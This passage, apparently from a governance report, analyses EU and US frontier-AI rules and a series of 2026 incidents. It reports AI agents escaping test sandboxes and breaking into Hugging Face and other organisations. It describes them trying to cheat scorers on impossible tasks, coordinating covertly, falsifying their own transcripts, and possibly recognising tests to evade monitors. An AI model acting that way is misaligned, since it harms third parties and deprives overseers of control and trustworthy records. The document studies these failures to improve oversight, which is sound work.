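ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fill the gap, because it carries no presumption of compliance. Signatories may still be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover what the chapter requires. For example, a company could use its ISO/IEC 42001 records to show that it has assigned responsibilities.

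### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require changes, restrict a model's sale or have it recalled, and impose fines. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. (Press reports sometimes mention 7 per cent, but that is the limit for prohibited uses of AI.)

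*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets inspectors ask a company for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that its own employees have. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the company or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

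The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the company has broken the law. Internal auditors under the three lines model have no such power to stop a release against management's wishes. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

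The AI Office may have too few staff for its powers. Shortly before enforcement began, only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports them and that the AI Office has set up a channel for whistleblowers. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise.

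#### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Borak's report appeared on the 26th.

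Many of the questions concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Providers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions on security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. A European Commission request under Article 91 of the AI Act must state its purpose and deadline, and it warns the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A risk officer can therefore tell colleagues that overstating how well the monitoring system works might lead to a fine.

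In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked into outside organisations during tests. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies had also voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

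In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. At that point the Commission was still gathering information. A group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged it to take further steps if necessary, ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

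#### Whether the Act covers a test

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. A company could argue that an agent was still being tested when it escaped from an evaluation, and that the Act would apply only once the model was released.

There are two reasonable replies. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches somebody else's servers is arguably being tested in those conditions, even if its developer didn't intend this. Second, Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if the duty began only at release. The second reply seems stronger for a model that the company already sells and is testing again. It is harder to argue that the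 exemption doesn't apply to a model that has never been on the market.

The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, which gives the Commission a better basis for questioning signatories about their test networks. But a voluntary code can't extend the law. If a court sided with the company, the commitment to contain unreleased models would depend mainly on the company's signature, which it could withdraw.

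### Three state laws in the United States

The US government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement with developers, which leaves the states to make binding rules. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. These laws interfere less with a company's internal organisation than the EU's code does, although California's covers one matter on which the EU's position is uncertain.

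#### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework.

The framework must describe the company's approach to matters including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, responses to incidents, and internal governance practices that ensure staff carry all this out. It must also describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The company does not have to adopt any particular standard, so it could explain that it uses parts of both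 ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework.

SB 53 expressly requires the framework to address catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that let an agent write much of its training code would therefore have to assess the danger even if it never released the agent.

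The whistleblower provisions may be as useful to a risk officer as the framework. A large developer must have an anonymous channel for staff to report certain dangers. It must send the person who reported a monthly update on its response and inform its officers and directors every quarter. This creates a second route to the board that doesn't depend on the head of research, but it works only if an employee notices the problem and trusts the channel.

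The law's definition of an incident is much narrower than the EU code's. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. A developer whose agent broke into another company's servers and read its files would probably not have to report it to California, whereas a signatory of the EU code would have five days to report a serious breach. California gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

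California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, which would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit over a broken safety promise.

#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, it follows California's approach in most respects, so a company that complies with SB 53 will already have much of the framework it needs. The biggest difference inside the company is likely to be the deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days. To meet it, engineers who see an alarm need to know whom to call, even at night.

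New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, which regulators routinely expect to have risk officers and internal auditors. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, which would have let the state challenge a release even if the company had followed its own framework exactly. The law therefore relies more heavily on what the company chose to write in its framework.

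#### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which makes it the most direct of the three laws about who tests the controls. California requires developers to explain how they use third parties, but this does not oblige them to have an audit, and a company that makes little use of third parties can say so.

An annual audit could find failures that an evaluation of the finished model would almost certainly miss, such as the 14 unmonitored training runs in the earlier example. It could also make internal audit more attractive to companies, because an outside auditor can rely on some of a good internal team's work. As with the yearly audits for ISO/IEC 42001, though, some test environments may be gone by the time the auditor arrives.

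#### SB 813 and a registry of auditors

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, differ in how they address who may call themselves an auditor, a question that arises when companies are required to hire one. Legislators can change a bill substantially after its introduction, so the 2025 versions are best read as proposed designs rather than current duties.

SB 813, by the state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. The attorney general would approve each body for a limited period, after examining its plan for reducing risk. Developers could volunteer for certification, and a certificate would help them defend themselves if somebody later sued over an injury or damaged property. This would give companies a commercial reason to meet criteria they hadn't written. But the certifying bodies would compete for customers, and a developer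 might choose the most lenient one. Much would depend on whether the attorney general was willing to withdraw approval from a body that certified too easily.

AB 1405, by the assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Such a registry makes it easier to find auditors and to spot those with a bad record, but it doesn't establish that they can judge whether a sandbox is secure.

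### When a company writes the rules it must follow

These laws turn voluntary promises into legal duties, but they leave much of the content to the companies. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to complete 3,000 test runs without an escape before each release, then releases a model after 2,900. Another developer promises "appropriate testing" and stops after 50. Under SB 53, the first developer may have broken the law and the second probably has not, even though the first has much better evidence of safety.

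The legally safest framework makes few exact promises, and a company can still keep a stricter policy that isn't legally binding. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to meet SB 53, and Nathan Calvin criticised it as weaker than the company's main policy, which suggests that the incentive to promise less is real. A company can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A company that narrowed a security requirement eight days before it had to meet it, as Anthropic did in 2025, could therefore wait until about three weeks after the requirement took effect to publish the change and its reasons.

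The EU's code reduces the problem in two ways. A signatory's framework must be "state of the art", so the AI Office can object that a threshold is too lenient even if the company has met it. The chapter also sets some limits itself, such as the minimum attacker a company must defend against and the deadlines for reporting incidents. The AI Office still has to rely heavily on information from the company. According to the open letter that Uuk describes, the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check them. The AI Office has 40 safety staff, so it probably can't yet repeat many of the evaluations it reads about.

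#### Would fixed rules age too quickly?

Defenders of this approach usually argue that legislators couldn't write good technical rules because the rules would be out of date within months. There is a lot of evidence for this. Anthropic has had to revise one of its thresholds twice, and OpenAI had to replace a public hacking test on which Astra got full marks. European standards bodies took about 29 months after the Commission's request to publish the first draft standard for public comment. A developer with a major release every 110 days would release eight models in that time.

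The defence is convincing for tests and capability thresholds, but much less so for the rest of a control system. Some rules don't go out of date when models improve, such as a requirement to log every run or a rule that the person who monitors a risk may not also run the research that causes it. Samwald and colleagues wrote quite specific rules of this kind without fixing a score for dangerous capability. Legislators could do the same and leave the tests to a body that can update them quickly. California already has a modest version of this, since its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers.

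An outdated rule also has some value. If a law required 3,000 runs without an escape and better agents later made that number too low, the company would still have to do the 3,000 runs. The serious risk is that a company would treat the outdated number as sufficient, so a fixed minimum works best with a duty to do more when evidence shows it is too low.

#### Costs and conflicting requirements

Companies also object to the cost. Meta complained that the code restricts innovation, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. Writing model reports, hiring evaluators and keeping records for years takes skilled people away from other work. This could be an obstacle for a small company, so California limits its main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, and the EU's code lets smaller firms simplify some of theirs.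 The concern seems weaker for a company that spends billions on computing power. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

The complaint about conflicting requirements is better founded, though most of the differences only duplicate work. A company could have to report the same break-in within five days in Europe, within 72 hours in New York if it meets the definition there, and not at all in California. The company can handle this by preparing a single report for the earliest deadline. California lets its emergency office accept a suitable federal reporting scheme in place of its own, which would help if Congress created one.

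A more awkward conflict can arise during inspections. The Commission may require a company to turn off any logging that could record what the inspectors do, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. This is reasonable, because a company that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them. But an inspector testing whether an agent can break out of a network may be running the kind of model that the company's safety rules forbid anyone to run without monitoring. The company and the Commission would need to agree beforehand on who keeps the logs and who can halt the run.

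## The 2026 testing incidents and the controls companies changed afterwards

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers without being instructed to. The European Commission is looking into some of these incidents, and California has gone to court over others. The companies already had safety frameworks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so the incidents are a rare chance to see which controls failed.

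### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Tens of thousands of agents each worked in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

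Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their results. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already sold.

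Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems and had administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July.

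Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Tom's Guide notes that METR is investigating Anthropic's cases too. Meta and Google also had cases, which involved the testing firm Irregular. METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

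### Which controls failed

#### Isolation of the test environment

OpenAI had tested its sandboxes, but their isolation depended heavily on one shared internal service with undiscovered flaws. Once that service failed, no independent barrier stopped the agents. Auditors would call this a design deficiency, because a necessary control was missing. Anthropic's incidents look more like implementation deficiencies, since the engineers meant to seal off the test environments but misconfigured them.

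OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards used in its commercial products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it means that containing the model depends almost entirely on the test environment. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with commercial ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software.

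The choice of tasks made matters worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to report them, would have taken less work than rebuilding a network.

#### Monitoring

OpenAI already had software that checked the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations. The internal audit in the earlier example would have found this kind of gap.

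OpenAI has since replayed the incident through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is a large improvement if it holds up, but OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour. The replay therefore probably overstates how well they would detect the next incident, which may look different.

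The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found some falsified output in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all of it small in scale, and saw no successful change to the original records. Auditors who rely on logs should still take this seriously, because the system being audited now has some ability to interfere with the evidence.

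#### Supervision of contractors

A developer that hires a firm such as Irregular may give it a dangerous model and make it responsible for containing that model. The developer's own monitoring might then cover only its own network, and its security staff might never see the contractor's settings. ISO/IEC 42001 includes optional controls on third parties, but it doesn't specify how closely a company must check a contractor's test network.

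An outside tester may be better than the developer at finding dangerous abilities but worse at containing the agents. The contract would need to specify who approves the network's configuration, who watches the agents, who can halt a test, and how soon the contractor must report an escape. The developer should also test the containment before the first run.

#### Escalation

OpenAI had several chances to act before July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and its message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July, but the leaders in charge of the response did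 not understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

The decision of 27 June is hard to defend, but it is understandable, because an alert about hacking can look like a sign that a hacking test is going well. Companies should therefore decide beforehand which actions are off limits even to an agent they have asked to hack, and who must stop the run if the agent takes one. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that this was not clear enough in June.

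Escalation was slower in the Australian case. California alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June (*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, International Business Times UK, 2026). The case concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. When someone finds an intrusion weeks later in old records, no alarm has gone off and there is no run to stop, so staff can easily put off escalating it while they establish the facts. Companies need a separate deadline for such discoveries, counted from the day someone first suspects an intrusion.

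#### Notice to those affected

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An alert about its internal systems on 19 July led OpenAI to connect the two investigations on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

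That was quick once OpenAI understood what had happened. The Australian government was not told until at least ten days after OpenAI learned of the access to the government's websites, and possibly nearly six weeks after, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. Either way, the notice came more than ten weeks after the access itself. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would not necessarily have helped, because it covers reports to regulators. A company could meet it without telling the owner of a hacked website.

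Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this claim, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Even so, the public record of such incidents depends heavily on what each company chooses to count and publish.

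### What the companies stopped and changed

Both companies halted valuable work. Much of it involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All work with the research model behind the attack | From 25 July |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
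| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | From late September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer |

#### OpenAI's pauses and wider monitoring

During the summer pause, OpenAI hardened its research environments, but the decision to restart stayed with the company. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the extra monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to alert staff within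 30 minutes of a concern. Under a rule that responders in June did not have, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

The rule was tested on 20 September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. (Singh gives the date as 2 September, but California's complaint and OpenAI's report, as relayed by the Press Trust of India, give the 20th.) According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. California alleges that the run continued for two hours after detection before human reviewers intervened. If that is right, OpenAI had largely fixed its detection problem but still couldn't stop a run as quickly as its rule required.

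OpenAI then halted tool use by its most capable models and restarted it on 1 October, with frontier training cut off from the live internet. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had therefore judged its safeguards sufficient before the outside testers reported, though their findings don't prove that the restart was premature, since a determined tester will usually find something. In November, OpenAI wrote that it now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

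The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a control working before release. In September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That failure falls outside the three areas in OpenAI's 2025 framework. OpenAI was right to act on it anyway, but there is no published threshold that outsiders can use to judge when the model will be good enough.

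#### Anthropic's changes

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations, paused its riskier training environments and reassigned engineers. It halted the evaluations in direct response to escapes during testing, but temporarily lost a source of independent evidence about its models' hacking ability.

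In February, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, so these stops and the later delay to its next model depended on management's judgement at the time.

### Safety cases before training

On 29 September OpenAI proposed that developers should make a safety case for a frontier training run before starting it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

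OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and involve three main claims. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the practices that would support each claim.

To support the claim that an alignment training run won't teach the model to misbehave, a developer would have people and AI agents check the training tasks for ones that reward cheating, and would penalise models that exploit flaws in a test. It would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which the run could not proceed. The software that assigns rewards should not have access to the model's reasoning. Otherwise, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning that monitors can't use.

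The containment claim is that even if a model misbehaves, it cannot escape. The evidence is repeated attacks on the sandbox, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could access. The attackers would include checkpoints, versions of a model saved partway through training. The developer would also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which is a sensible response to the tampering in July.

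Finally, the developer would claim that its monitoring can catch dangerous behaviour in time. To support this, it would need evidence that the monitor has high recall, which means it catches a large share of harmful actions. It would also need a system that alerts an on-call person and automatically pauses the run. Developers can measure recall fairly directly by staging misbehaviour. In the earlier audit example, the monitor caught 27 of 30 staged actions, a recall of 90 per cent.

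The containment claim is probably the easiest to test before a run, but the run may produce a more capable model than any of the checkpoints used to attack the sandbox. The developer would therefore have to update its case as training went on. The alignment claim is harder to test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that much can be learned from test results about behaviour in other settings.

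The claims also depend on one another. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. But a model that recognises tests might behave well during alignment checks, hold back when attacking the sandbox and avoid detection during monitoring exercises. That one ability could undermine all three safeguards and make the true rate of joint failure closer to one in ten. A good safety case would have to address this possibility explicitly.

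Approval would remain inside OpenAI, under the same safety reviews, advisory group and board committee as its other decisions about frontier models. In September, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and by November it said it had introduced them. Without agreed criteria for how much evidence is enough, the reviewers must both set the standard of proof and decide whether the case meets it.

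### Evaluators inside the company

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators with employee-like access in AI companies as a stronger outside check. The evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and study how a company builds and deploys its models. Amodei said they should also be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

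The METR investigation at OpenAI shows why access and time matter. The investigators had two days on site, later extended to six, to review about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the scope, which Greenblatt notes excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out the narrow window of dates. The investigation therefore examined the agents' behaviour well but was hardly an audit of OpenAI's controls.

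METR took no payment beyond free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. However, Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admit that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. Paying evaluators from a neutral fund would not remove that pressure as long as companies can choose whether to give them access.

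#### Anthropic's progress

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Details of access and reporting were still unsettled when Anthropic announced the choice. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would cover their own costs.

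As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. Its promise of no editorial control therefore does not yet cover every evaluator. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information without seeking approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

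#### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the assessors' tasks.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
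| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase, with a broader test of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

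Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how missing evidence limits its conclusions. Apollo plans two public reports. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it often approves each member of the research teams.

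These projects are useful, but they don't give the assessors the access of an employee, who can normally ask any colleague a question. All three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, and the pilots may lead to more. The most important omission for internal control, identified by thezvi, is that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

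### Did the controls work?

The favourable reading is that the companies found serious problems, stopped profitable work and told the public. OpenAI shut down the model that led the attack, paused training it badly wanted to continue, and published a technical report that was often embarrassing. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it. A company determined to hide its failures would have done much less, and regulators should be careful not to make disclosure so damaging to a company that the next one keeps quiet. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

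A company should have prepared for a problem familiar to the whole industry. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. His allegations about OpenAI's culture remain unproven, but OpenAI's own chronology supports much of the case against its controls. Staff saw unauthorised internet access in May, responders let a compromised evaluation continue in June, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

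Isolating a hacking test is meant to keep outsiders from being attacked, and in July the controls failed to do that. Stopping work afterwards was a competent recovery, but it should not count as evidence that prevention worked. The recovery in Australia was worse because it included a long delay in telling the government.

The September incident is harder to judge. The isolation failed again despite two months of hardening, but OpenAI noticed within minutes and stopped far more work than the single affected run. The assessment depends largely on whether that run really continued for two hours. An auditor could probably determine this in an afternoon from the alert records and training logs.

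## Limits on what AI agents may do without a human

A company could avoid many incidents like those of 2026 by making a person approve every step an agent takes, but the agent would then work at the person's pace and the company would lose most of the benefit. An agent left alone overnight gets far more work done, but a mistake in the first hour can grow for another seven before anyone notices. Companies can reduce this trade-off by working out which steps need a person's approval.

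### How long and how widely agents work alone

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tests can't reliably measure anything longer. The model itself may finish such tasks much faster, but a model that fails this often needs somebody to check its results.

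The research company Forrester, quoted by ITWeb, reports that agents can now work independently for days or even months, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have demonstrated such systems.

Ordinary businesses are more cautious. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 enterprises by HfS Research and Infosys, an IT services company. Almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys has an interest in finding that companies need help, but the results are consistent with the general pattern. The most autonomous agents are probably inside the AI companies, like the tens of thousands that OpenAI ran in its July hacking evaluation.

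### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers sorted automation into levels long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that regulators can base rules on such a scale.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on the role of the user. For an agent that handles a company's bills, the levels might look like this:

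| Level | The user's role | How the bills get paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk works through the bills and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent agree on a plan and divide the bills, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks the clerk for advice, such as which bills to dispute |
| 4 | Approver | The agent pays the bills and stops only when it is stuck or needs a signature |
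| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything, and the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

On this scale, the developer chooses how autonomous an agent is, so even a very capable agent works at level 1 if it has to wait for instructions. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little harm. A company can therefore make an agent safer by removing tools or by making it ask a human more often.

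Feng and colleagues think that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that developing one may be justified in a closed environment. OpenAI's agents in July worked at roughly this level, but their environment turned out not to be closed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is true only if "fully autonomous" means more than not requiring approval.

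The same compendium describes another scale, in which the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is the consultant and the agent does most of the work. A contract that limits an agent to "consultant level" should therefore specify which scale it uses.

#### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or METR, should issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", a reasoned argument that the agent won't exceed that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a different environment, it would have to renew the certificate.

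To find an agent's level, testers would first give it tasks to do without human help. If it reached the required success rate, they would class it as level 5. Otherwise they would let a person approve its actions, then advise it, and so on, until it reached that rate. But an agent may fail alone either because it is designed to stop and ask permission or because it isn't capable enough. A model upgrade could make the second kind of agent fully autonomous, so the rule about renewal is important.

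### The means of limiting an agent

A company can begin by limiting what an agent can reach. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents. The title uses "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order on terminology. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that an agent have access only to what its task requires, run on single-use machines where possible, and connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway.

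Such permissions are a much stronger limit than instructions. An agent told not to open the salary records might open them anyway, but one without access would first have to get past the security controls. Gartner's George Spafford told ITWeb that written policies "cannot physically stop an agent from making a destructive error".

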